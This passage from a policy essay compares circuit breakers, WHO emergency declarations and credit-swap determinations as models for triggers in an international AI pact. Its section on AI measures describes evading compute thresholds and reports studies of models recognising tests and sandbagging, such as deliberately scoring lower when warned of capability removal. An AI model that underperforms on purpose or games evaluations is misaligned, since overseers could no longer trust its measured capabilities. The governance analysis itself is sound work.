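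The WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, tested the magnet effect more directly, using detailed records of trades and quotes around the four halts. Its sample was stocks near the cut-off for inclusion in the S&P 500, according to Global Trading, a trade publication. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. The WFE is not neutral, because it represents the businesses that run circuit breakers. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but it did not report a formal test.

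The evidence on what happened after the halts is no clearer. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both increased immediately after trading resumed. But people also bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and the study concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. The SEC found the evidence inconclusive on whether the halts calmed the market, partly because three of them came within six minutes of the opening and left almost no earlier trading for comparison. It also found that the halts did not appear to have harmed the market.

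The Chinese and American results may be compatible. China's two thresholds were close together, and the second closed the market for the day. The American rule of 1997 had the same two features, and the MWCB Working Group reports a view that they may have added to the selling after the first halt. In March 2020, traders faced only a 15-minute pause, with the next threshold six percentage points away, so they had much less reason to rush to sell than traders who feared being shut out for the rest of the day.

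Even if the magnet effect is real, it is no reason to doubt that a particular halt was valid. In 1997 the industry decided that the halts had been unnecessary, and the exchanges changed the thresholds for later ones. Under the permanent rule, the exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any halt and review any day on which the market falls more than 5 per cent. These reports and reviews give traders who dislike the rule an opportunity to argue for changing it without denying that the index fell.

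Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. He told Vereckey that the data from March 2020 showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold, so the market would probably have coped without the halts. His approach could prevent needless halts, but it would replace a rule with a standard that someone would have to apply in the middle of a crash. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026), a study of S&P 500 futures, describes a similar trade-off between simple, transparent rules and the pricing distortions that halts can cause.

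### What an AI measure would need

An AI trigger could work like a circuit breaker only if it were based on a number with properties similar to those of the S&P 500. The table compares the index with two obvious candidates, training compute and models' scores on standard tests.

| Condition | S&P 500 | Training compute | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can calculate it without the accused party's help | Yes | No, only rough estimates | Only for models they can use |
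| It is available while there is still time to act | Yes, throughout the day | Usually only to the developer | Only after someone runs the test |
| It closely tracks the danger | Fairly closely | Loosely | Loosely |
| The threshold keeps its meaning over time | Yes, as a percentage of the last close | No, as training methods improve | No, as models near the maximum score |
| Those who must respond already control the activity | Yes | No, not across rival states | No, not across rival states |
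| The response is brief and ends by itself | Yes, at Levels 1 and 2 | The parties could agree on this | The parties could agree on this |

Rivals could fix some of these problems by agreement. They could name an organisation to calculate the number, publish its method and rehearse the response every year. They could also start with a pause of a few days that lapses unless they renew it, since a more harmful response gives the accused party more reason to dispute the finding. They could revise a compute threshold on a fixed date each year so that it doesn't become outdated as the 250-point rule did.

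A circuit breaker depends on public data and on an exchange that can stop trading. No current AI measure meets either condition, and agreement on wording would not change that. Share prices are public because trading produces them, whereas a developer owns the records of its training runs and can keep them secret. A developer can also decline to submit its most capable model for testing. No organisation can stop AI training in both the United States and China as an exchange can stop trading.

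Compute thresholds also lack a direct link to the danger. A 7 per cent fall in share prices is itself a large part of what regulators worry about, whereas a compute threshold can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Someone therefore has to interpret the compute figure, much as the World Health Organization has to judge whether an outbreak is an international emergency.

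## WHO emergency declarations as triggers certified by an authority

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, can declare an outbreak a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC). This is a declared trigger because WHO's elected head, the Director-General, has to judge that the outbreak meets the conditions, and no count of cases or deaths sets it off.

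Those conditions come from WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), which took effect in 2007 and legally bind 196 states. A PHEIC is an "extraordinary event" that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. In Kaplow's terms, this definition is a standard rather than a rule. Doctors can reasonably disagree about what counts as extraordinary, and a government that expects to lose tourists or exports has a reason to disagree.

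### From a first case to a declaration

The procedure starts with the government of the country where the outbreak is. Annex 2 of the regulations contains a decision chart, and a few diseases on it need no judgment at all. The government must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events it works through four questions, as *Global Public Health Security* explains:

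- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

A laboratory can settle whether a patient has polio, so the list of four diseases leaves little to dispute, and a similar list of AI incidents would be attractive for the same reason. But a case of a listed disease triggers only a notification to WHO. The Director-General still has to decide whether it is a PHEIC, so *Which Virus Will Cause the Next Pandemic?*, a review of viral threats, is wrong to describe the four diseases as "automatically a PHEIC".

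The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first death. Under the regulations, national authorities should also assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so WHO should hear within about three days of such a report reaching the capital. These deadlines don't help if a rural clinic doesn't recognise the disease or the government keeps quiet. Some countries kept quiet under the 1969 rules to avoid economic sanctions, as David Heymann of the think tank Chatham House told the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022.

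WHO can also act on reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as doctors, journalists or neighbouring states. It must ask that government to verify the reports, and the government has 24 hours to reply. If the government rejects WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share its information with other states. Governments changed this "may" to "should" in amendments adopted in 2024, the text of which is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024).

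Under Article 12, a Director-General who believes that an emergency is under way first consults the affected state, and the two have 48 hours to agree. The Director-General then asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts which measures to recommend and, if the two have not agreed, whether there is an emergency. The Director-General picks the committee's members, who should include an expert nominated by the affected state. That state can put its case to the committee but cannot ask to postpone the meeting. The committee only advises, and no state has a veto like the one Russia used to end the chemical weapons inquiry in Syria.

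A declaration obliges WHO to do several things but requires very little of its member states. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports, which lapse after three months unless extended. The regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice".

### An outbreak taken through Annex 2

In May 2026 an Ebola outbreak caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus was spreading in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 16 May the authorities there had reported 8 laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026). Ebola is not one of the four diseases for which a single case is enough, so the four questions apply.

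| Question | Evidence by 16 May 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious effect on public health? | 80 suspected deaths, at least four health workers dead, no approved vaccine or treatment | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Unusual clusters of deaths in the community, though Ebola had struck the same region in 2018 | Yes, but open to argument |
| Significant risk of international spread? | Two confirmed cases in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, in travellers from Congo | Yes |
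| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | WHO thought it necessary to advise countries against closing borders | Probably |

Two yes answers trigger the duty to notify, so a reluctant government would have to overturn three of these four to escape it. It could argue against the second and fourth, but the first and third would remain. Denial would have been easier before the cases in Kampala, because the risk of spread was still a forecast. The test is therefore easiest to dispute early in an outbreak, when a warning would be most useful, and becomes harder to dispute as the outbreak worsens.

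Without waiting for many more confirmed cases, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus by his own account declared an emergency on 18 May, and he told WHO's member states that no Director-General had ever done so before convening the committee, according to allAfrica's *Uganda*. He said he had first consulted the Congolese and Ugandan health ministers. Article 12 permits a declaration before the committee meets if the affected states agree. A hostile government could still have objected, because the same article requires a Director-General to consider the committee's advice.

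The early declaration did not contain the outbreak in Congo. Uganda had no new cases after 16 July, but the committee considered the epidemic's growth in Congo to be "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, and spread to Kenya and Nigeria. WHO called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding its operations. In updated recommendations published on 27 November, it again called for better security, along with faster research (WHO, 2026). A later declaration might have made matters worse, and the early one may have contributed to Uganda's success. But certifying an emergency quickly does not provide the money, staff or safe roads that a response needs.

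### The declarations since 2009

| Outbreak | Emergency Committee's advice | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | In favour | 25 April 2009 |
| Polio | In favour | 5 May 2014 |
| Ebola, West Africa | In favour | 8 August 2014 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika virus | In favour | 1 February 2016 |
| Ebola, Congo | Against three times, then in favour | 17 July 2019 |
| COVID-19 | Divided, then in favour a week later | 30 January 2020 |
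| Mpox | Against in June, no consensus in July | 23 July 2022 |
| Mpox, new strain | In favour | 14 August 2024 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | Not yet convened | 18 May 2026 |

WHO made its first emergency declaration quickly. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* reports that WHO convened the committee by teleconference within 48 hours of deciding to do so. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* reports that WHO declared the emergency the same day and that the committee proposed that countries watch more closely for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness.

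In June 2009 WHO also moved to the highest phase of a separate pandemic scale, which activated vaccine purchase contracts that some governments had signed in advance. The virus proved milder than many had feared. In 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from drug manufacturers. WHO had kept the committee members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure, so outsiders could not check whether the members had similar ties. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing, but by then the secrecy had fed suspicion of industry influence.

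In 2014, critics said WHO had waited too long. It reported the Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March and declared an emergency 138 days later, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières had called it out of control in June. That month, WHO officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries and damage their economies, according to internal emails later obtained by the Associated Press. An outside panel appointed by WHO called the delay unjustifiable.

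In 2018 and 2019 the committee met three times about an earlier Ebola outbreak in Congo and each time advised against a declaration. When it met for the third time, in June 2019, at least 1,346 people had died and the virus had just crossed into Uganda. Acting chair Preben Aavitsland said the committee saw "really nothing to gain" from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, allAfrica reported. Jeremy Farrar, director of the medical charity Wellcome, thought a declaration would have been justified and would have raised political support and money. The committee changed its advice in July, after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

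Aavitsland's remark was about gains and losses, which the definition of a PHEIC does not mention. The definition requires an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk and may need a coordinated response. Officially, the committee found that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria, although it accepted that there was an emergency in Congo and the region. It is sensible to consider whether a declaration would help, and the regulations do tell the Director-General to weigh interference with international traffic. But anyone who used the published definition to predict the committee's decision would have been misled.

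*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations* (Mullen et al., 2020, *BMJ Global Health*) found a similar problem across the whole record. It compared 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks, checking which of the three criteria each statement cited and how it explained the decision. The committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently, and many statements did not explain which criteria the outbreak had met. The members may have reasoned more carefully in their private meetings than in the short statements they issued afterwards, but governments and the public have to judge the decision from the statements.

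*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020) is a member's account of the committee's meetings. The 15 members met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly over whether to declare an emergency. Several thought it was too early, with few cases outside China, and disliked having only two options, a full emergency or none. They met again on 30 January, when laboratories had confirmed nearly 8,000 cases in China and 18 other countries, and Tedros declared an emergency that day. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. Critics suspected WHO of deferring to China, and publishing a tally of the members' positions, with their reasons, would have left less room for speculation.

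Tedros handled a split differently in July 2022, when mpox, a viral disease that had long circulated in parts of Africa, was spreading on other continents. Nine committee members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Opponents cited the small number of deaths and the risk of stigma for gay and bisexual men, who accounted for most cases. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency anyway and made the division public. The regulations plainly allow him to overrule the committee, so critics who thought he had judged wrongly still had no grounds to dispute his authority.

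### The new "pandemic emergency"

After their first meeting on COVID-19, the committee members suggested that WHO consider an intermediate alert level below a full emergency. Governments instead added a level above a full emergency. They adopted this and other amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, after considering more than 300 proposals, according to Think Global Health. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025.

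A "pandemic emergency" is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The disease must:

- be spreading widely in several states;
- be exceeding what their health systems can cope with;
- be causing substantial social or economic disruption;
- require rapid, fair and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

For the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. This lets WHO act before hospitals are full, but it also requires the Director-General to make several forecasts, and a government can contest each one. The regulations give no numbers for "widely" or "substantial". In May 2026, WHO judged that the Ebola outbreak did not reach the new level.

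The new level is supposed to trigger more effective international collaboration, according to Health Policy Watch. But the amended text's main duties apply at both levels. For example, WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines and medicines in any PHEIC. Under the separate Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, the higher level would require participating manufacturers to offer WHO a share of their vaccine production. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reported that in September 2026 governments were still negotiating the annex that would govern this sharing. Until they finish, declaring the higher level adds almost nothing to the response that a PHEIC already triggers.

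Even so, some governments rejected the amendments. The United States sent its formal rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad (2025). US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. claimed that the amendments opened the door to propaganda and censorship, in a post reproduced in *Canada's governor general quietly locks the country into the WHO's expanded pandemic* (2025), a Rebel News article hostile to them. The text does tell countries to develop the capacity to address "misinformation and disinformation" in a health crisis, but this is one item in a long list of national capacities, and it gives WHO no power to censor anyone.

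When the amendments took effect, 11 of the 196 parties had rejected them, according to New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*. Italy was one of them, although the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1129* (2025) had invited EU members to accept without reservations. New Zealand rejected them in March 2026, according to Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*. Barnett, a critic of the amendments, counts twelve rejections and notes that two of the countries, the United States and Argentina, have since left WHO. Governments were more willing to support a non-binding text. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics with only three votes against, according to Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026).

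Countries that rejected the amendments but remain in the system are still bound by an older version of the regulations. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, they can accept every fact about the disease and still reply that the category does not exist for them. The dispute over American standing in the Iran case depended on a similar point. An AI pact that its members amend could develop the same weakness unless it specifies which version applies in an emergency.

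### Judgment or a fixed number

A fixed number would take the decision out of the Director-General's hands, so nobody could accuse WHO of delaying a declaration to spare a country such as Guinea or China. Suppose that WHO had to declare an emergency once laboratories had confirmed 100 cases of a disease, at least one of them in a second country. Under this hypothetical rule, WHO would have declared an emergency for West African Ebola in late April 2014, more than three months before it actually did. It would have declared one for COVID-19 by 20 January 2020, ten days before the actual declaration.

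But the rule would not have fired in mid-May 2026, when laboratories had confirmed only ten Ebola cases in the two countries. It would also fire constantly for measles and cholera, which cross borders every year. Each disease would need its own threshold, and nobody could have set one for COVID-19 before the disease existed. Counting confirmed cases also rewards a government for testing slowly. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, which paid out based on case and death counts, had related problems.

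The case for discretion is strongest when the danger is new and the early data are poor, which will often be true of AI. But discretion let WHO officials in 2014 worry about offending governments when they should have been assessing an epidemic. It also makes an honest decision hard to defend. Critics accused WHO of serving drug companies when it declared an emergency in 2009 and of appeasing governments when it held back in 2014 and 2020. Outsiders often could not tell how WHO had reached its decisions, so almost any motive was plausible, and the conflicting accusations do not show that it was neutral.

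To reduce this suspicion without giving up its discretion, WHO could require every committee to publish its finding on each criterion, the number of members on each side and members' financial interests. The Director-General could still overrule a committee, as Tedros did over mpox, but would have to explain which finding he or she rejected.

These reforms would matter more if a declaration required states to act. At present, a government that disagrees with one can ignore the recommendations, as many did in early 2020 when they restricted travel from China against WHO's advice. Rival states have thus accepted a single official certifying emergencies while the response is optional. That is little evidence that the United States or China would accept the same official's judgment if it required them to shut down a data centre.

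## How triggers are gamed and how they misfire

When a trigger is based on a fixed number, everyone knows exactly what to arrange or avoid. Gaming a trigger means meeting or avoiding its wording while defeating its purpose. If the threshold is 10^27 operations, a developer who plans a run of 9.9 × 10^26 to stay under it is gaming the trigger. A developer who stops at the same point because the money ran out is not gaming it, even though inspectors would see the same figure. Gaming differs from fraud because a gamer's records can be completely accurate.

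One test for telling gaming from honest error is whether the party would have acted the same way without the trigger. This is hard to establish, but it affects how the trigger should be repaired. Better measurement will usually fix an honest error, such as a faulty meter or a badly placed threshold, but someone who is gaming the trigger will adapt to the repair too.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose 20 of 100 large training runs exceed a compute threshold, and 16 of those 20 are dangerous, compared with 4 of the 80 below it. Governments then require runs that exceed the threshold to halt. The developers of 12 dangerous runs redesign them to stay below it, and nobody else changes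 anything. Now 4 of the 8 runs above the threshold are dangerous, as are 16 of the 92 below it, so the trigger catches 4 of the 20 dangerous runs instead of 16.

A party that would gain from the response has the opposite incentive, to make the trigger fire. Investors have done this with credit default swaps.

### How the swaps market certifies a default

A credit default swap works like insurance on a borrower's debt, except that the buyer need not own any of the debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a "credit event" occurs. For companies, the main credit events are bankruptcy, failure to pay and, in most of the world outside the Americas, forced debt restructuring. An auction then sets the debt's price, and the seller pays the difference between that price and the debt's face value. When the swaps on Codere, a Spanish gaming company, paid out, the auction valued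 its bonds at 54.5 cents on the dollar, so sellers owed 45.5 cents for each dollar insured, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone May Do Its Cleverest CDS Trade Again*.

Buyers and sellers of credit default swaps (CDS) once had to agree on whether a credit event had occurred, which often led to disputes. After the 2008 financial crisis, the industry created Determinations Committees to make one ruling for the whole market (IFR, *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'*, 2025). Each committee is meant to have 15 voting members, ten banks and five investment firms.

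The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, publishes the procedure in its *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023). Anyone with a relevant swap can submit a question, supported by public evidence. If a member agrees to take it up, the committee normally meets within a few days. It must vote by the end of the second business day after that meeting, unless 80 per cent of voters agree to extend the deadline. Ruling that a credit event has occurred also takes 80 per cent of the votes, or 12 if all 15 members vote, so four members can block a ruling. Outside reviewers then choose between the competing answers. The committee's secretary publishes how each firm voted.

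The voting firms often hold the swaps they rule on, so they can make or lose money from their own decisions. The membership rules make this almost inevitable. Banks qualify from lists ranked by trading volume, and an investment firm that applies to join must show more than $1 billion of swap activity in individual borrowers. A member may abstain only if it or an affiliate is the borrower in question, so owning the swaps is not grounds for abstaining.

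The credit derivatives industry wanted its determinations committees to include people who understood the market and would decide quickly, and it lets only the firms' lawyers take part, not their traders. Simon Firth, a Linklaters lawyer who led a review of the committees, told a 2025 conference that they had handled their conflicts well, but conceded that the arrangement "looks pretty funny" to an outsider. His review recommended up to three independent members, according to Mondaq's *Comprehensive Review of the Functioning of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees*.

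The industry created a separate governance committee in July 2025, and in June 2026 ISDA (2026) announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence would take over the administration. But trading firms also sit on the new committee. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) listed Citadel, Elliott, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan among the attendees at its April meeting.

### Hovnanian's deliberate default

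Hovnanian Enterprises is a large American housebuilder. In late 2017 it agreed to refinance some of its debt with GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone. GSO held swaps that would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted. It offered Hovnanian cheap financing, and in return Hovnanian promised to default on purpose. Mondaq's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* sets out how the plan would work:

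1. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's existing notes.
2. The terms of Hovnanian's new notes would forbid it to pay the subsidiary the $1.04 million of interest due in May 2018.
3. A Determinations Committee would be likely to rule that this was a failure to pay.
4. GSO and other buyers could then collect on their swaps.

Hovnanian would be withholding money only from its own subsidiary. The size of the purchase mattered because a failure to pay counted only if it reached $1 million. The notes paid 8 per cent a year in two instalments, so missing a payment on $26 million of notes came to $1.04 million, while $24 million would have produced only $960,000. Thomson Reuters' *Opportunistic Credit Default Swap Strategies* (2018) pointed out that the low threshold also let companies trigger swaps on their debt without setting off defaults on their other debts.

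GSO had $333 million of swaps at stake, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Said to Slash Its Position in Controversial CDS Trade* (2018). If the auction had valued the debt at, say, 60 cents on the dollar, GSO would have collected about $133 million. A healthy company's bonds would not normally trade that low, but the refinancing also created new notes due in 2040, which could trade well below face value and pull the auction price down.

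Solus, a hedge fund, sued to stop the deal, alleging market manipulation. A federal court declined to block it on 29 January 2018, according to Mondaq's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian*. In April the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US market regulator, warned that manufactured credit events might amount to manipulation, according to K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018). Hovnanian skipped the payment anyway. The parties then settled and waived the promise not to pay, so no credit event occurred.

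Blackstone completed its Codere deal in 2013, inducing the company to delay an interest payment. This triggered the swaps and earned Blackstone public ridicule on an American comedy programme. Blackstone replied that its deal had helped keep the company afloat, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Had One Odd `Daily Show' Moment. Another Looms*. That defence has some force, since Codere needed the money and the sellers could read the contracts they signed. But sellers set their fees by estimating how likely a company is to run out of money, and they cannot easily estimate how likely a buyer is to pay a solvent company to default. Former ISDA chief Robert Pickel wrote in support of the Hovnanian lawsuit that nobody would be able to price swaps if such deals spread, according to IFR's *Investors cry foul over Blackstone's CDS fraud*.

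The critics accepted that the companies had missed their payments but denied that a default arranged with a swap buyer should count. An AI trigger could provoke the same objection. Suppose a pact halts all frontier training once any AI system copies itself outside its developer's network. A company that has fallen behind could benefit from the halt, so it might leave a weak model badly guarded and wait for it to copy itself out. The leading company would call the emergency a fake even though every log and server record was genuine.

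### The 2019 change to the definition

ISDA published its fix in July 2019. Under the wording quoted in Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol*, a missed payment no longer counts if it neither results from nor leads to "a deterioration in the creditworthiness or financial condition" of the borrower. A guidance note lists signs that a default may fail this test, for example that the company's affiliates hold all the unpaid debt or that other lenders have not generally demanded early repayment. A plan like Hovnanian's would show the first sign and probably the second.

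The change took effect in January 2020 for swaps on companies, and more than 1,300 firms agreed to apply it to their existing contracts, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020). The package also made it harder to use new bonds issued at a steep discount to push down the auction price.

Before the change, a committee mainly had to determine whether the company had paid. Now it may also have to judge the company's financial health, which Shearman & Sterling's *ISDA Proposes Amendments to the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions* (2019) described as a subjective determination. ISDA (2019) wanted ordinary defaults to still clearly count, and most of them probably still do. But a firm that stands to lose from a genuine default can now also dispute the company's financial health, and the committee members who decide may hold the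 same swaps.

### When an objective trigger misses the harm

A trigger can also fail when nobody games it. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the gap between what a contract measures and the loss it is supposed to cover. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, which paid investors high interest. If an outbreak met set conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, and it would go to poor countries. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 confirmed deaths and at least 20 deaths in a second country.

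The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people, more than eight times the death toll the World Bank's bonds required. But the bonds paid nothing, because too few cases reached Uganda to meet their second-country condition. Their defenders could fairly reply that the World Bank had designed them for epidemics that cross borders, and that a separate cash fund did send money to Congo. A looser trigger would also have cost more in interest. But for the Congolese, the second-country condition had nothing to do with how bad the epidemic was.

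The bonds did pay out for COVID-19, but late. The conditions for a coronavirus included a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak and continued growth in cases in the eligible countries. The firm that did the calculations found that the outbreak had met all the conditions by 31 March 2020, two months after WHO declared an emergency. By the time the firm announced this in mid-April, more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. The payout of about $196 million, including money from related swap contracts, went to 64 countries and averaged about $3 million each.

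Jamaica's catastrophe bond allows a cleaner comparison because two hurricanes tested the same contract. The bond provided $150 million of cover and paid out according to a storm's path and central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island and did severe damage, but the pressure in the relevant zones was not low enough to trigger a payout. The government defended the bond as one layer of protection among several. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa struck the island directly, with some of the lowest pressure ever recorded at landfall in the Atlantic, and the bond paid in full. That payout covered less than 2 per cent of the roughly $8.8 billion in damage.

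Scientists with no stake in the bond measured the pressure both times, and hardly anyone disputed the readings. People argued instead about whether the contract was a good one. Unlike a hurricane, an AI developer can read the trigger's terms, look for dangerous activity that they don't measure, and deliberately pursue it.

### How AI measures could fail

A developer could get around a compute threshold by splitting up the training. If the threshold is 10^27 operations per run, it could train a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, stop, and then continue from the saved weights in two more runs of the same size. The finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^27 operations, but no single run would have crossed the threshold. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by counting the cumulative compute used to train a model. A developer could still get around that rule by training a small model on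 the answers of a large one.

Tests of what a model can do have a different weakness, since a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard. In late 2024 Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, tested models on high-school-level hacking puzzles. It reached a success rate of 95 per cent with ordinary prompts, standard software tools and repeated attempts, while earlier teams had reported 29 and 72 per cent. The teams used different models, so better testing does not explain the whole difference, but a trigger set at 80 per cent would have fired only for Palisade. A developer who wanted to stay under it could test without the tools, and it would be hard to prove that this was deliberate.

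The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave AI models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one test and one real case at random, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

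A model that recognises a test does no harm unless this changes the result. Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI models, examined this in December 2024. It gave models multiplication problems and a document to read. One version of the document said that the developers would remove the model's arithmetic ability if it scored above 50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 per cent right when it had a reason to do well and 34 per cent when it read this warning. Three of the six models Apollo tested showed some drop of this kind.

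Those models are now old, and the set-up was artificial because the document spelled out the consequences. But a public AI trigger would spell them out too, and later models could learn about it from their training data. More recent evidence is about conduct rather than ability. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that, in about 13 per cent of one set of automated safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Models may therefore behave better in tests than elsewhere, and tests of autonomous replication would face the same problem.

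### Tighter wording and its price

Drafters can make a trigger harder to dispute by adding conditions, as the World Bank did with its pandemic bonds. Each new condition prevents some false alarms and leaves the accused party less to argue about once all the conditions are met, but it also makes the trigger more likely to miss a real emergency. If each of five independent conditions holds in 90 per cent of real emergencies, all five hold in 59 per cent.

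Requiring most of the indicators instead of all of them recovers much of the loss. Suppose a pact uses three independent indicators, each of which catches 90 per cent of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet months.

| Trigger fires when | Emergencies caught | Quiet months with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator crosses its threshold | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two do | 97.2% | 0.7% |
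| All three do | 72.9% | 0.01% |

The middle rule, which requires two of the three indicators to cross, is also harder to game. Someone would have to suppress two indicators to avoid the trigger or fake two to set it off. If all three had to cross, suppressing one would be enough to avoid it. These counts assume that the indicators are independent, but a developer that hides a training run defeats both the compute count and the tests.

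Anti-avoidance clauses deal with schemes that the drafters did not foresee. ISDA's creditworthiness test, for example, targets people who manufacture a trigger. An AI pact would also need clauses against people who avoid one. It could count all the runs that contributed to a model together, and treat a capability as present if the developer withheld normal tools from the testers. Certifiers could also insist on training the model further themselves. In experiments with models taught to hide an ability until they saw a password, training on a few good worked examples was often enough to restore it. Such clauses bring back some of the judgment that a fixed number was supposed to remove. Drafters can limit the damage by listing specific signs of gaming, as ISDA's guidance does, and by requiring whoever alleges gaming to prove it.

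Sometimes changing the response is easier than changing the trigger. In April 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee discussed debt restructurings by European companies, where the payout can depend on technical points about when the trigger was met. Members generally supported letting buyers settle with the whole package of assets that lenders receive in a restructuring. The exact timing would then matter less, and some members saw no need to clarify the trigger.

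Revision works best on a schedule. Codere's late payment exposed the weakness in 2013, but the swaps industry's fix did not take effect until 2020, after a second scandal. Firms that both buy and sell swaps had reason to accept the fix, since a loophole could hurt them on the next contract. A state that benefits from a loophole in an AI pact may have no such reason and could refuse every amendment. The parties could get around this by agreeing at the outset that the compute threshold falls by a set percentage each year unless they vote to keep it, so a state that blocked the vote would be left with the stricter threshold.

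## Who certifies that a trigger has occurred

If a developer splits one large training run into three smaller ones, somebody has to decide whether they count as one run under the pact. The parties can give that job to several kinds of certifier, each of which makes some denials harder and others more tempting.

| Certifier | Denial it makes harder | Denial it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The affected party | "It did not happen", if the party is admitting its own failure | "You invented it", if the party gains from the response |
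| A single official | "Nobody with authority has decided" | "The official is serving one side" |
| An expert committee | "The evidence does not meet the definition" | "The experts used the wrong method" |
| A joint panel of rivals | "The judges all belong to the other side" | "The panel never agreed, so nothing happened" |
| A court | "You had no right to invoke the pact" | "The court has no jurisdiction over us" |
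| A published rule | "The judges were biased" | "The number does not measure the danger" |

An affected party is most believable when it admits something embarrassing. Rivals have little reason to doubt a company that reports the theft of its own model weights, because the report exposes it to lawsuits and awkward questions. They would reasonably doubt a government that denies training models in secret, or one that announces an emergency that would halt a competitor.

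A single official can act fastest, as the WHO Director-General did over Ebola in May 2026. But pressure on that one person can be enough to change the decision, and critics will suspect pressure even when there was none. A committee is harder to pressure, though a government that dislikes its conclusion can usually find an expert who interprets the data differently.

The accused side chooses some members of a joint panel. If those members confirm the event, their government can hardly call the verdict hostile, so it will try to choose people who won't confirm it.

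Both Washington and Beijing have refused to accept a court's authority. In 1985 the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice, denying that the court had jurisdiction. China refused to take part in a case about the South China Sea and dismissed the 2016 ruling against it as void. Courts are also slow. Nicaragua waited two years for its judgment.

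The parties can also have one body record what happened and another decide how to classify it, as the treaty banning nuclear tests does.

### The nuclear test ban: one body measures, governments judge

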